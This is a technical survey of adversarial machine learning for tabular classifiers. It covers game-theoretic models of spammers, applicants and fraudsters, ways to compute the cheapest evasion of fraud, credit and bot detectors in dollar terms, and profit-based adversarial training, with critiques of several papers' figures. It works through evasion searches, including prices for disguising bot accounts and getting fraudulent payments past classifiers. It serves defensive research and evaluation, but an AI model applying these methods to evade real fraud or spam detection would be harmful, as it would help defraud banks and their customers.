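For TwitterBot, the gain is the account's number of followers, while the costs are in dollars. Subtracting the cost from the gain therefore treats each follower as worth $1, which would make it reasonable to spend up to $5,000 on an account with 5,000 followers. A defender should replace the $1 with an estimate of what a follower earns the bot's owner.

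### Why the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

When the thief resells a $2,000 phone for $1,000, the victim loses $1,000 more than the thief receives. A defence can also affect the thief's profit and the victim's loss differently. If a new security check raises the price of a usable card from $20 to $23, the thief's profit on a $25 payment falls from $5 to $2, but he still attacks and the victim still loses $25. If the price rises to $26, he stops, and the victim loses nothing. The attacker's profit therefore helps a bank predict which attacks will happen, but the bank needs to know its own losses to decide how much each one matters.

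In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues built this distinction into a game between a spammer and a filter, with separate payoffs for each. In their experiments, when a spam email gets through, the spammer gains 20 points and the filter's owner loses 1. When the filter blocks an honest email by mistake, its owner loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points and the spammer gains nothing. The spammer therefore has no reason to try to get honest emails blocked. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is always the other's gain, that would be his most profitable attack.

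Every missed spam email is worth 20 points to the spammer, so he has the same limit for each one. If a word costs 1 point to add, he can add up to 20 words. He is in effect a cost-bounded attacker whose budget comes from his gain rather than an arbitrary choice.

Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter accounts for these edits. For each incoming email, it calculates the probability that a spammer started with a more obvious advertisement and made the cheapest changes that would get it past the old filter. The table shows how many of 481 spam emails each filter missed when blocking a legitimate email carried a 10-point penalty.

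| Spammer's method | Old filter | Improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The improved filter blocked at most one of the 2,412 legitimate emails, but it was given the spammer's exact costs and gain, and the spammer was still trying to beat the old filter. When the two kept adapting to each other in the word-adding game, they never settled on fixed strategies. Words that helped the spammer in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again in the round after that.

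*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) also models an attacker who must balance adapting to the classifier against pursuing his own aims.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) starts from the defender's losses. It uses a table of how much each kind of error harms the classifier's owner. For example, classifying malware as harmless might count as 1 and the reverse as 0. The training method tries to guarantee that no change within an L-infinity limit can cause a harmful error, and it ignores the other errors. "Cost" in the title refers to the defender's losses, and the method assigns no cost to the attacker's changes. The harm depends only on the two classes involved, so a missed $15 fraud would count as much as a missed $2,000 one. Zhang and Evans tested the method on handwritten digits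 and small photographs, which they acknowledge have no obvious table of harms.

In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) instead use a table that lists which errors benefit the attacker, and the defender trains against every table she considers plausible. They show that standard adversarial training is the extreme case in which she considers every possible table. On CIFAR-10 photographs, training this way lowered accuracy without an attack from 93.1% to 79.8%. The resulting classifier got 45.5% right against an attacker who wanted any error, but 69.9% on average against attackers who wanted one particular wrong answer for each class.

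Knowing what the attacker wants should help less in fraud detection, because there are only two classes. With a table of classes, the defender can rule out attacks that make honest payments look fraudulent, but no others. The important factor is how much each payment is worth, which such a table can't record.

### Applicants who respond to a rule

People who try to pass a classifier don't always mean harm. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with unread books. The paper models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The school publishes its classifier, and each applicant then decides whether to change his record.

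The applicant's payoff is 1 if the school accepts him and −1 if it rejects him, minus the cost of any changes he makes to his record. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so he changes his record only if doing so costs less than 2. This limit is the same for every applicant, even if some value a place more than others.

The important difference from fraud is that both sides can win, as when a good college admits a good student. Hardt and colleagues contrast their work with earlier zero-sum games and wrongly cite Dalvi and colleagues as an example. The spammer and the filter in that paper have separate payoffs that don't sum to zero.

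Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use nearly the same game to ask what a stricter rule does to applicants who deserve to be accepted. Their measure, social burden, is the average amount that such an applicant would need to spend to pass:

$$\text{burden}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\, f(x')=1} c(x, x') \ \Big|\ y = 1\Big].$$

Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and unreliable borrowers start paying to improve their records. The lender can raise its cutoff to keep them out, but reliable borrowers just below the new cutoff must then pay too. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy from a stricter cutoff increases this burden. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. A fraud model that counts only the attacker's profit omits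 these costs.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) is the closest precursor to assigning each record its own gain. It gives each person a number r, which measures how much they want a positive decision and is negative if they want to avoid one. In its Covid-19 example, people with paid leave wanted a test, while some people without it avoided one for fear of losing income. A person changes their record if doing so costs less than the absolute value of r.

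In all of these games, the gain determines how much the attacker or applicant will spend:

| Model | What success is worth | Most he will spend |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | 20 points for every spam email | 20 |
| Hardt and colleagues | 2 for every applicant | 2 |
| Milli and colleagues | 1 for every applicant | 1 |
| Sundaram and colleagues | r, different for each person | the size of r |
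| Kireev and colleagues | g(x), different for each record | g(x) − τ |

Sundaram and colleagues studied how this variety affects learning. They found that, for classifiers that add up weighted features, letting r vary doesn't increase their bound on the number of examples the defender needs, as long as a given change costs the same for everyone. If the cost also depends on the starting record, as it does with credit piggybacking, their measure of difficulty becomes infinite even with two features. Finding the best classifier can also become computationally intractable. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out methods that work well on real data, but they help explain why practical defences rely on approximations.

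Some costs make the problem much easier. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for separable costs, which have the form

$$c(x, x') = \max\big(0,\ c_2(x') - c_1(x)\big).$$

Books fit this form, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Credit piggybacking on a single score also fits. A $20 charge for switching between two types of card doesn't, because it applies in both directions and no pair of functions c₁ and c₂ can produce that. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast method can always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, unless P = PLS. Researchers believe these two classes of problems are different.

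### Recent games limit similarity instead of profit

Not all recent game models of evasion include a gain. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) uses a bilevel model, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker then changes his emails to get past it. If several changes work equally well for him, the model assumes that he picks the one that harms the defender most.

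In this model, training against an attacker with no restrictions can prepare a classifier for emails that no spammer would send. In one example, a spam email warns that the reader's account "has been compromised" and asks him to click a link. Rewording it slightly gets it past the filter, but a string of random letters evades the filter even better, so the attacker prefers the random letters.

Benfield and colleagues prevent this by requiring a minimum similarity between the original email and the new one. They compute similarity from a language model's numerical representations of the two texts, with identical texts scoring 1. The reworded email scores 0.992 and the random letters score 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 allows the reworded email but not the random letters.

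Benfield and colleagues trained classifiers on the earliest 2,000 messages in a collection of emails and in another of Amazon reviews, then tested them on later years. The classifiers from the restricted game beat ordinary logistic regression in every year. However, these results use the best setting for each test year, which a defender couldn't know in advance. The comparison between settings is more informative. Over 100 random starting points, the loosest minimum, 0.9, consistently had the worst median score, which supports their view that training against an unrealistically free attacker produces a worse classifier.

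A gain that depends on the changed record would also exclude the random letters. An unreadable email sells nothing, so its gain would be zero and any cost would make it a loss. The similarity limit makes every email above 0.9 equally attractive to the spammer, whereas a gain could also reflect how many sales he loses by toning down his message. Estimating those sales would require data that the defender may not have, while a similarity score needs only the two texts.

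## Measuring what it costs to evade a classifier

Once a bank has a price for each change, it can state a classifier's robustness in dollars. For each record, the natural measure is the cost of the cheapest change that gets the attacker the decision he wants:

$$c^*(x) = \min_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x)} c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to } x' \text{ getting that decision}.$$

If c*, the lowest cost of getting a fraudulent payment past the classifier, is $20, a thief with a $10 budget can't get it through, and a thief who would gain only $15 has no reason to try. Finding c* takes a search, because a few changeable features can combine into a very large number of records.

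### Attacks as routes through a graph

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats this search as a route-finding problem. Each record the attacker could produce is a node in a graph. An edge leads from one record to another if a single change turns the first into the second, and each edge is weighted by the cost of that change. An attack is a path from the original record to one that the classifier gets wrong, and its cost is the sum of the edge weights along the path. Edges have a direction, so raising a feature can cost more than lowering it. Numeric features have to change in steps, and large steps make the search faster but can miss a lower-cost attack.

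Uniform-cost search examines records in order of cost, so the first one that evades the classifier has the lowest cost. It's slow on large graphs. A* search is faster because it adds an estimate of the remaining cost to each record's current cost, and it still finds the lowest-cost attack if that estimate is never too high.

Kulynych and colleagues used uniform-cost search to calculate the cost of evading a Twitter-bot detector that was 88% accurate. Online services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, and the attacker could add these but not remove them. Of the 41 bots tested, 70% could evade the detector, at an average cost of $35.70.

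### The greedy attack

Kireev and colleagues kept the graph in 2023 but used a simpler search. At each step, their attack tries every affordable change to one feature and takes the one with the largest rise in score per dollar:

$$\frac{f(t) - f(v)}{c(v, t)}.$$

Here v is the current record, t is the candidate, and f is the score for the class the attacker wants, which is "honest" if the attacker is a thief. The attack stops when the classifier changes its decision or no untried candidate fits the attacker's budget. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on trees as well as neural networks.

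Suppose a payment has an honesty score of 0.30 and needs more than 0.50 to get through.

| Change | Rise in score | Price | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.04 | $0.10 | 0.400 |
| Email domain | 0.06 | $0.20 | 0.300 |
| Card | 0.30 | $20.00 | 0.015 |

If the rises simply add together, the attack changes the device, then the email domain, then the card, which costs $20.30 in total. Changing the card alone would have been enough, so the first two changes waste 30 cents.

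The attack can waste far more on a payment close to the threshold. Suppose the score is 0.499, a new device would raise it to 0.501, and a new card would raise it to 0.95. The device raises the score by 0.020 per dollar and the card by 0.023, so the attack buys the card and pays 200 times the minimum. This happens because the attack counts the whole rise in the score, including the part beyond the threshold that the attacker doesn't need.

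Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy attack with uniform-cost search on the IEEE-CIS payments. The greedy attack's average cost was 1.03 times the minimum against the neural network TabNet and 1.80 times over all three model types. The median was 1, so at least half of the attacks had the minimum cost, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. An exact search is feasible on this dataset because only three features can be changed. Home Credit has 28, which gives a greedy search many more chances to miss the lowest-cost attack.

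The greedy attack also succeeded more often against TabNet, and at lower cost, than a version of the gradient attack PGD that Kireev and colleagues had adapted to use their prices and valid categories. They acknowledge that no comparison with earlier attacks can be entirely like for like.

### Exact costs for tree ensembles

For tree ensembles, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the cheapest evasion exactly. A tree checks only which side of a threshold each feature falls on, so the attacker never needs to move a feature further than just past a threshold. This leaves a finite number of values to consider. They express the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear conditions on variables, some of which must be whole numbers, together with a total to minimise:

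1. Each comparison in the trees gets a variable, which is 1 if the comparison is true of the changed record and 0 if it's false. Extra conditions keep these consistent, since a tweet with fewer than 4 hashtags also has fewer than 8.
2. Each leaf gets a variable too, and exactly one leaf per tree is active, the one that the comparisons lead to.
3. The votes of the active leaves must add up to the decision the attacker wants.
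4. A solver looks for the lowest total cost that meets all these conditions.

Kantchelian and colleagues minimised Lp distances. Chen and colleagues later gave each feature one weight for raising it and another for lowering it:

$$\min \sum_j \Big( w_j^{+}\,[x'_j - x_j]^+ + w_j^{-}\,[x_j - x'_j]^+ \Big),$$

where [·]⁺ replaces a negative number with zero.

For example, suppose a detector classifies a tweet as spam if it has 4 to 7 hashtags, and a spammer starts with 6. Adding two hashtags gets him past the detector, and so does removing three. An ordinary distance favours adding two. If adding a hashtag costs 2 and removing one costs 1, however, the first option costs 4 and the second costs 3, so he removes three. With p₄ for "fewer than 4" and p₈ for "fewer than 8", the solver minimises

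$$4 - 4p_8 + 3p_4,$$

which equals 3 below 4 hashtags, 0 from 4 to 7, and 4 from 8 upwards. The solver needs only one cost for each interval, so the same method would work with a price that rises unevenly, such as the cost of improving a credit score.

Chen and colleagues used this attack on an undefended detector of Twitter spam links. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1, weighted negligible-, low- and medium-cost changes 1, 2 and 4, and ruled out high-cost changes. The detector was 99.38% accurate, but the lowest-cost evasion had an average cost of 0.010, equivalent to moving one negligible-cost feature by 1% of its range. These units are enough to rank classifiers but not to tell whether an attack would be profitable.

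An exact answer can take a long time to compute. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. Chen and colleagues note that finding a single attack can take up to an hour. On one boosted model that Kantchelian's group had hardened against attack, the solver was still running after a day, so they reported the best attack it had found after an hour.

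### Results on undefended classifiers

Kireev and colleagues attacked logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet classifiers on the IEEE-CIS payments. The table shows the average success rate of the greedy attack, which keeps one candidate record at each step, and of wider searches that keep 10 or 100.

| Attacker's limit | Greedy (1 record kept) | 10 records kept | 100 records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
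| $10 budget | 45.32% | 45.32% | 45.32% |
| $30 budget | 56.57% | 56.01% | 56.53% |
| Must break even | 56.22% | 55.65% | 56.18% |
| No limit | 68.20% | 56.01% | 56.53% |

A $10 budget doesn't cover a new card, so most of the successful attacks at that budget cost no more than 30 cents. Raising the budget to $30, which is enough for a new card, increases the attack success rate by about 11 percentage points.

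The narrowest search's 68.20% success rate with no spending limit is hard to explain. Changing all three features costs $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can produce every record that one with unlimited money can. The last row should therefore match the $30 row, as it does for both wider searches. Kireev and colleagues write that the success rates for the three widths are within a percentage point of each other, but with no limit they differ by about 12 points. Until someone explains the difference, about 56.5% is the safer estimate of a well-funded attacker's success rate.

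The average profit from a successful attack ranged from roughly $10 to $125, depending on the classifier. TabNet was at the top of that range, and nearly every attack on it succeeded. On Home Credit, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000, but this mostly reflects the assumption that the borrower keeps the whole loan.

On the TwitterBot data, the greedy attack succeeded 80.24% of the time with a budget of $1,000 per account. When each attack had to break even, with each follower valued at $1, the success rate fell to 21.63%. Most of the accounts could be disguised within the $1,000 budget, but doing so cost more than the account was worth.

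### What the usual measures get wrong

If a greedy attack evades a classifier for $20, the minimum cost of evasion is at most $20. A defender needs a lower bound on that cost instead. Even if the greedy attack fails, a better search might succeed.

To speed up the search, Kulynych and colleagues multiply A*'s estimate of the remaining cost by a factor such as 5, which made it about a thousand times faster in their tests. With a factor of 5, the attack it finds costs at most five times the minimum, so if it finds a $20 attack, no attack in the graph costs less than $4. This guarantee holds only if the estimate, before it is multiplied, is never higher than the true remaining cost. Such an estimate is easy to compute for a linear classifier but takes much more computation for a neural network.

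Kireev and colleagues calculate attack success rates using only records that the classifier originally got right, which can make an inaccurate classifier look safer than it is. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower than against TabNet, but logistic regression was only 62% accurate. The attack success rate leaves out any fraudulent payments the classifier already missed, which a thief could make without disguising them.

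Average cost and average profit cover only the successful attacks, so average cost can fall and average profit can rise when some attacks become impossible. In the Twitter-bot experiment, Kulynych and colleagues also priced a harder attack, in which the detector had to be at least 75% confident that the account was human. For any given bot, this can't be cheaper than just getting past the detector. Yet the highest cost fell from $281.60 to $218.20, because the harder attack was possible for only 19% of the bots and the most expensive cases dropped out.

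A defence can have the same effect. Suppose a thief can get four payments past a bank's classifier, and a new defence then blocks the three smallest.

| Payment | Cost of attack | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $20 | blocked |
| $60 | $20 | $40 | blocked |
| $100 | $20 | $80 | blocked |
| $500 | $10 | $490 | $490 |

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 25% |
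| Average cost of a successful attack | $17.50 | $10.00 |
| Average profit from a successful attack | $157.50 | $490.00 |
| Total profit | $630 | $490 |

The thief's total profit fell by 22% under the defence. The success rate overstates this effect, suggesting that the defence stopped three-quarters of the problem, and both averages wrongly suggest that it helped him.

Total expected profit is a better main measure:

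$$\sum_x \Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x)} \big(s(x')\,g(x) - c(x, x')\big)\Big]^+.$$

Here s(x') is the chance that the attacker gets his money. It is zero if the classifier stops the record, and otherwise it is the chance that nobody catches him later. The sum covers every fraudulent record and lets the attacker leave a record unchanged at no cost, so it also includes fraud that the classifier misses without any attack. An attack that isn't worth making adds zero. A tester can subtract any setup cost once at the end, as Carlini and colleagues do in their formula for the value of a cyberattack. The total will understate the attacker's profit if the search for attacks is weak.

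Kireev and colleagues found that one defence on the Home Credit dataset increased the attacker's profit. They measured average profit per successful attack, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the attacker earned more in total. Multiplying that average by the success rate gives the profit per record attacked, which is a fairer comparison.

### Measuring the defender's loss

The attacker's total profit still isn't what the bank loses, and a bank choosing between classifiers also has to count ordinary mistakes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) gives a simple break-even rule. It assumes that every attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds, that every attack on a robust one fails, and that all errors cost the same. If A is the ordinary classifier's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of predictions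 that are attacks, the robust classifier is better when

$$A\,p > z.$$

With 90% accuracy and a loss of two percentage points, attacks would have to make up more than 2.2% of all predictions. The cost of training the robust classifier would raise that figure.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, measured an attack on a credit-default model by its effect on the lender's expected loss. The expected loss on each loan is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the lender would lose, times the amount owed. The attack raised the total from 15,070.90 to 15,841.35 notional units, or about 5%.

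The result is measured in money, but the attacker is still norm-bounded and can change each standardised feature by up to 0.05 at no cost. The attacker also seeks any error, including one that makes a good borrower look bad, whereas a real applicant wants to look safer than they are.

The loss measure also appears to use the model's own default probabilities. If so, a successful attack by a real applicant would lower the measured loss. Suppose a borrower owes $10,000, half of which the lender would lose in a default, and uses a forged payslip to cut his predicted risk of default from 40% to 10%. The expected loss falls from $2,000 to $500, although he is no more likely to repay. To avoid this, a lender could run the attack on the applications for past loans whose outcomes it knows, then add up the actual losses on the loans the classifier would still approve or newly approve.

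Most recent tests don't measure money. Dyrmishi and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers had not agreed on which practical considerations should guide tests of attacks on tabular data. In November 2026, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* still limited the size of the attacker's changes and judged the attack partly by how much more damage it did than random noise of the same size.

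## Training neural classifiers against a spending or profit limit

A price list can also go into adversarial training. The defender then trains on the worst change the attacker can afford instead of the worst change within a fixed distance:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x),\ c(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

In 2023, Kireev and colleagues proposed training neural networks against attackers with a fixed spending limit, along with a version in which the limit depends on what each record is worth to the attacker. The main difficulty in both is finding altered records that raise the network's loss and stay within the limit, and doing so fast enough for training.

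### Why the search attack is too slow

The greedy search needs thousands of scores from the classifier to attack a single record. Kireev and colleagues said in their conference talk that this takes 1 to 10 seconds per record. That is fast enough for testing, but the defender has to attack every record again during training as the network changes. One pass through 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days. Their IEEE-CIS networks trained for 400 passes, which would take at least 15 months at that rate.

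The gradient attack PGD is much faster, since it can attack a batch of 2,048 records at once in 20 gradient steps. But PGD needs a continuous space, and affordable records are separate points. For example, no valid payment lies between one made with a Visa card and one made with a Mastercard. Kireev and colleagues therefore train with PGD on a continuous region that contains the affordable records, and use the slow search only to test the finished classifier.

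### A continuous region around each record

They build the region in two steps. An encoding φ turns each record into a list of numbers, and a relaxed cost $\bar c$ applies to any such list, whether or not it describes a real record. The relaxed cost must never exceed the real one:

$$\bar c(\phi(x), \phi(x')) \le c(x, x').$$

The training attack can then use any point whose relaxed cost is within the budget. These points form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays in the region, so PGD can project any point outside it to a single nearest point inside.

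For categories, the encoding is one-hot. The relaxed cost is the price of the cheapest available change, $m_i$, times half the L1 distance, because a full switch changes two columns by 1 each. Each numeric feature has one price per unit for lowering it, $p_j^-$, and another for raising it, $p_j^+$. With z for the encoded record and z' for the changed one, the total is

$$\bar c(z, z') = \sum_{i\ \text{categorical}} m_i \cdot \tfrac12 \|z_i - z'_i\|_1 \;+ \sum_{j\ \text{numeric}} \Big( p_j^-\,[z_j - z'_j]^+ + p_j^+\,[z'_j - z_j]^+ \Big),$$

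where [·]⁺ again replaces a negative number with zero.

Suppose a thief has a Visa card and can buy a Mastercard for $20 or an American Express card for $25. The relaxed cost of either switch is $20, which is correct for the Mastercard and $5 too low for the American Express. A relaxed cost can be too low but not too high, so the region of points within budget at the relaxed cost includes every record the attacker can afford. A classifier that withstood every point in that region would therefore withstand every affordable record. Training doesn't guarantee this, since PGD tries only some of the points and the network may still misclassify some of those.

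The region also contains many points that no attacker could produce. For $10, the training attack can move halfway from Visa to Mastercard, or set the Mastercard column to 1 while leaving the Visa column at 1, which describes a payment made with both cards. Cheap features can move further because the relaxed cost doesn't keep columns between 0 and 1. With a device price of $0.10, a $10 budget would let the attack raise a device column from 0 to 200.

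These extra points can reduce accuracy. On IEEE-CIS, an attacker can make the same changes with a budget of $1, $3 or $10, but the training region grows with the budget. A network trained at $10 therefore learns, unnecessarily, to rely less on the card type than one trained at $1. A simple remedy would be to freeze any category whose cheapest change costs more than the budget, and the region would still contain every record the attacker can afford.

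### Prices that are not proportional to the change

Some numeric costs aren't linear, as with the credit scores that get harder to raise. The method can handle such a cost if it has the form K|ψ(x) − ψ(x')| for some invertible function ψ. The defender encodes x as ψ(x), which makes the cost K times an ordinary distance.

Kireev and colleagues write that this encoding should be the inverse of ψ, but it should be ψ itself. For a cost of K|eˣ − eˣ'|, they encode x as ln x, when the right encoding is eˣ. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 0.12K, but under their encoding it would cost 0.69K, so the region could leave out changes the attacker can afford. Their credit-score example correctly uses ψ, log₂(1 − x), so the error is probably only in the explanation.

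### Projecting a change back within the budget

A PGD step often takes the change over budget, and the projection then finds the closest change that the attacker can afford. Since the relaxed cost is a weighted L1 distance, this means cutting each part of the change back in proportion to its price:

$$\delta^*_j = \mathrm{sign}(\delta_j)\,\max\big(|\delta_j| - \lambda w_j,\ 0\big).$$

Here $w_j$ is the price per unit in the direction of the change, and λ is the smallest number that brings the total cost within the budget. Kireev and colleagues prove that the projection never reverses the direction of a change, so the defender knows in advance whether to use the price for raising a feature or the price for lowering it.

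Suppose raising feature 1 costs $1 per unit and lowering feature 2 costs $2 per unit. The gradient step proposes raising the first by 5 and lowering the second by 4, for a total of $5 + $8 = $13. With a budget of $8,

$$\lambda = \frac{13 - 8}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.$$

The projection takes 1 unit off the first change and 2 off the second, leaving (4, −2), which costs $4 + $4 = $8.

With a budget of $2, the same formula gives λ = 2.2, which would subtract 4.4 units from the second change. That change is only 4 units, so it becomes zero, and the first must shrink to 2 units. As the budget tightens, the attack drops expensive changes first, much as a real attacker would.

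The rest is ordinary adversarial training. The defender changes each record in 20 gradient steps, scaling each step to a fixed length and applying this projection after it, then updates the network on the changed records.

The printed pseudocode for the projection leaves out the factor of one half for categories, although the formulas and the proof include it. If the experiments used this pseudocode, a full card switch would have cost $40 in training instead of $20, and a $30 budget wouldn't have covered it.

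### A separate limit for each record

To defend against an attacker who wants a profit of at least τ, Kireev and colleagues replace the single budget with the attacker's spending limit for each record, max(g(x) − τ, 0). The rest of the procedure stays the same.

With τ = $50, a $30 payment has a limit of zero, so the network trains on it unchanged. A $60 payment has a limit of $10, and a $267 payment has a limit of $217, more than enough to change the device, email domain and card. Training therefore applies the strongest attacks to the payments that a thief would most like to get through.

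This training also covers many attacks by someone with a flat budget of ε. If a record is worth at least τ + ε, its limit is at least ε, so the region includes every change that attacker could make to it. Records worth less than τ get no protection of their own.

### What a defence has to beat

A bank can make its classifier immune to the assumed attacker by ignoring every feature the attacker can change. A more complicated defence is worth using only if it is more accurate than this masked baseline. The table shows the accuracy that Kireev and colleagues report on unaltered records.

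| Classifier | TwitterBot | IEEE-CIS | Home Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.680 |
| Masked | 0.773 | 0.685 | 0.556 |
| Random guessing | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

On TwitterBot, masking the features an attacker can change lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or about seven of the dataset's 3,400 accounts. Even a perfect defence could hardly improve on that, so Kireev and colleagues tested none there. The undefended classifiers were easy to fool because they relied on features they barely needed. However, masking protects only against changes to the features that are masked. The price list covers likes, retweets, tweets and replies, but Kireev and colleagues also mention that an attacker can buy accounts of a different age. If the masked classifier relies on account age, the attacker can still evade it.

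Masking lowers accuracy more on the other two datasets, by 7.0 and 12.4 percentage points. Adversarial training could recover some of this accuracy because an attacker with a limited budget can't afford to change every feature. For instance, if thieves can spend only $10, the classifier can still use the card type.

On IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.83 for an undefended XGBoost classifier and 0.77 for TabNet, the neural network they then defended. A masked XGBoost classifier might therefore be more accurate than a defended TabNet, and a bank should compare the two before retraining.

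### Four pairings of defence and attacker

Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet against flat budgets and against profit margins, then tested each version against both kinds of attacker. On IEEE-CIS, the training budgets ranged from $1 to $30 and the margins ranged from $0 to $500. On Home Credit, most budgets were between $1 and $10,000 and most margins were between $300,000 and $800,000.

| Trained against | Attacked by | IEEE-CIS | Home Credit |
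|---|---|---|---|
| Flat budget | Flat budget | Works up to the assumed budget | Works up to the assumed budget |
| Profit margin | Profit-seeker | Fails only if he accepts less profit than assumed | Similar, with some gaps |
| Profit margin | Flat budget | Helps, especially with a low τ | Helps a lot, even with a high τ |
| Flat budget | Profit-seeker | Helps, but costs too much accuracy at $30 | Helps little, and backfired at $4,000 |

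When defenders guess the attacker's goal correctly, training protects the classifier roughly up to the spending or profit limit they assumed, but the protection can disappear above that limit. For example, a Home Credit classifier trained against a $10 budget let an attacker with $1,000 make a large profit.

On Home Credit, networks trained with the profit-based defence for margins below $500,000 didn't fully stop attackers who wanted larger profits. This is odd because those attackers can spend less on each loan than the training assumed, so in principle the training region covered all their options. But adversarial training only makes attacks harder to find, and the test used a different and sometimes stronger attack than the training did.

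On IEEE-CIS, an attacker with $30 can set all three features as he likes, so a robust classifier can learn nothing from them and can at best match the masked classifier's accuracy. In the experiment it was less accurate, perhaps because the training region also contains so many impossible payments. In their talk, Kireev and colleagues present the $30 network as the strongest defence against flat budgets, but by their own standard a bank should drop the three features instead.

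Flat budgets probably failed on Home Credit because they were too small. A profit-seeking borrower might spend $200,000 to get a $500,000 loan, which is twenty times the largest budget listed for training. At a training budget of $4,000, the average profit from a successful attack was higher than with no defence. Flat-budget training uses the same budget for small and large loans, so it may have stopped attacks on small loans but not the more profitable attacks on large ones, which would raise the average.

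Kireev and colleagues also compared the defences at equal accuracy. Profit-based training consistently left a profit-seeking attacker with less profit. Against an attacker with a flat budget, flat-budget training did better when the budget was small, and profit-based training did better at the largest budgets. They therefore recommend profit-based training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. That is a reasonable default on these two datasets, though the defender has to estimate the attacker's gains as well as costs.

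### Why a high margin costs little accuracy

On Home Credit, training for a margin of $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Only loans above $1 million have a spending limit greater than zero at that margin, so the network trains normally on the rest and can still use income, occupation and credit scores to judge most applicants. With a margin of $300,000, the training attack alters far more loans, and the network has to give up more of the information in those features.

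The protection seems to extend to loans that the training attack did not alter. A network that has learned to rely less on an outside credit score for very large loans may also rely on it less for smaller ones.

Average accuracy may make this trade look better for the lender than it is. The training alters the records of the largest loans, so any new mistakes are likely to fall mainly on those loans. Accuracy counts a wrong decision on a $1.2 million loan the same as one on a $50,000 loan. A lender should therefore measure the money lost through wrong decisions before and after the defence, including profit lost by turning away good borrowers.

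### When the thief can also change the amount

All of this assumes that the attacker can't change his gain. In another experiment on IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the payment amount, which is also his gain, and charged him $1 for each dollar he added.

This made little difference to attacks on undefended classifiers or on networks trained against flat budgets. Profit-based training still made every network more robust than no defence, but robustness no longer varied consistently with τ, and some networks trained for a high margin were harder to attack than ones trained for a low margin. Kireev and colleagues suggest this happened because the training assumed a constant gain.

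The prices help explain this. Raising the amount adds as much to the thief's gain as to his cost, so he can raise it as far as he likes to get past the classifier and still have the same limit for everything else. The profit-trained network's training had included no attacks that changed the amount. A flat-budget attacker can't raise the amount so freely, because every dollar he adds uses up part of his budget.

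In the main text, Kireev and colleagues write that dropping the constant-gain assumption doesn't significantly affect their results. That is fair for the attacks, but a defender's choice of τ may not matter in the same way once thieves can set the amount. The experiment also leaves out stolen cards, where raising the amount costs the thief nothing.

### How far the results reach

Kireev and colleagues defended only TabNet. Their method needs gradients, so it can't train XGBoost.

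They also treat the features the attacker can change as independent and add up their prices, which can break the guarantee that the region contains every record the attacker can afford. The $100 registration changes four address columns, whose prices add up to $400, so training with a $100 budget never includes that change.

Most of the prices are assumptions, so the dollar figures only show how the defences compare under one price list. The results also don't rule out an affordable attack, because the greedy test attack can miss an evasion.

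### A tighter region

Later in 2023, a second paper with the same first author, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* by Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, corrected some of the relaxation's weaknesses. It requires each block of one-hot columns to contain no negative numbers and add up to 1. The training attack can still use a payment that is half Visa and half Mastercard, but it can't use both cards in full or raise a device column to 200. To project onto this smaller region, the method alternates between correcting the one-hot blocks and bringing the cost within the budget until the change satisfies both constraints.

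They also price each target value separately, which matters most for email domains. A thief can buy some addresses for $0.12, while an earthlink.net address requires a subscription that they price at $50, and some domains no longer accept new users. The earlier relaxation charges the cheapest price for every switch, so the network learns to give little weight to any domain, including ones that are good evidence of an honest customer because thieves can't get them.

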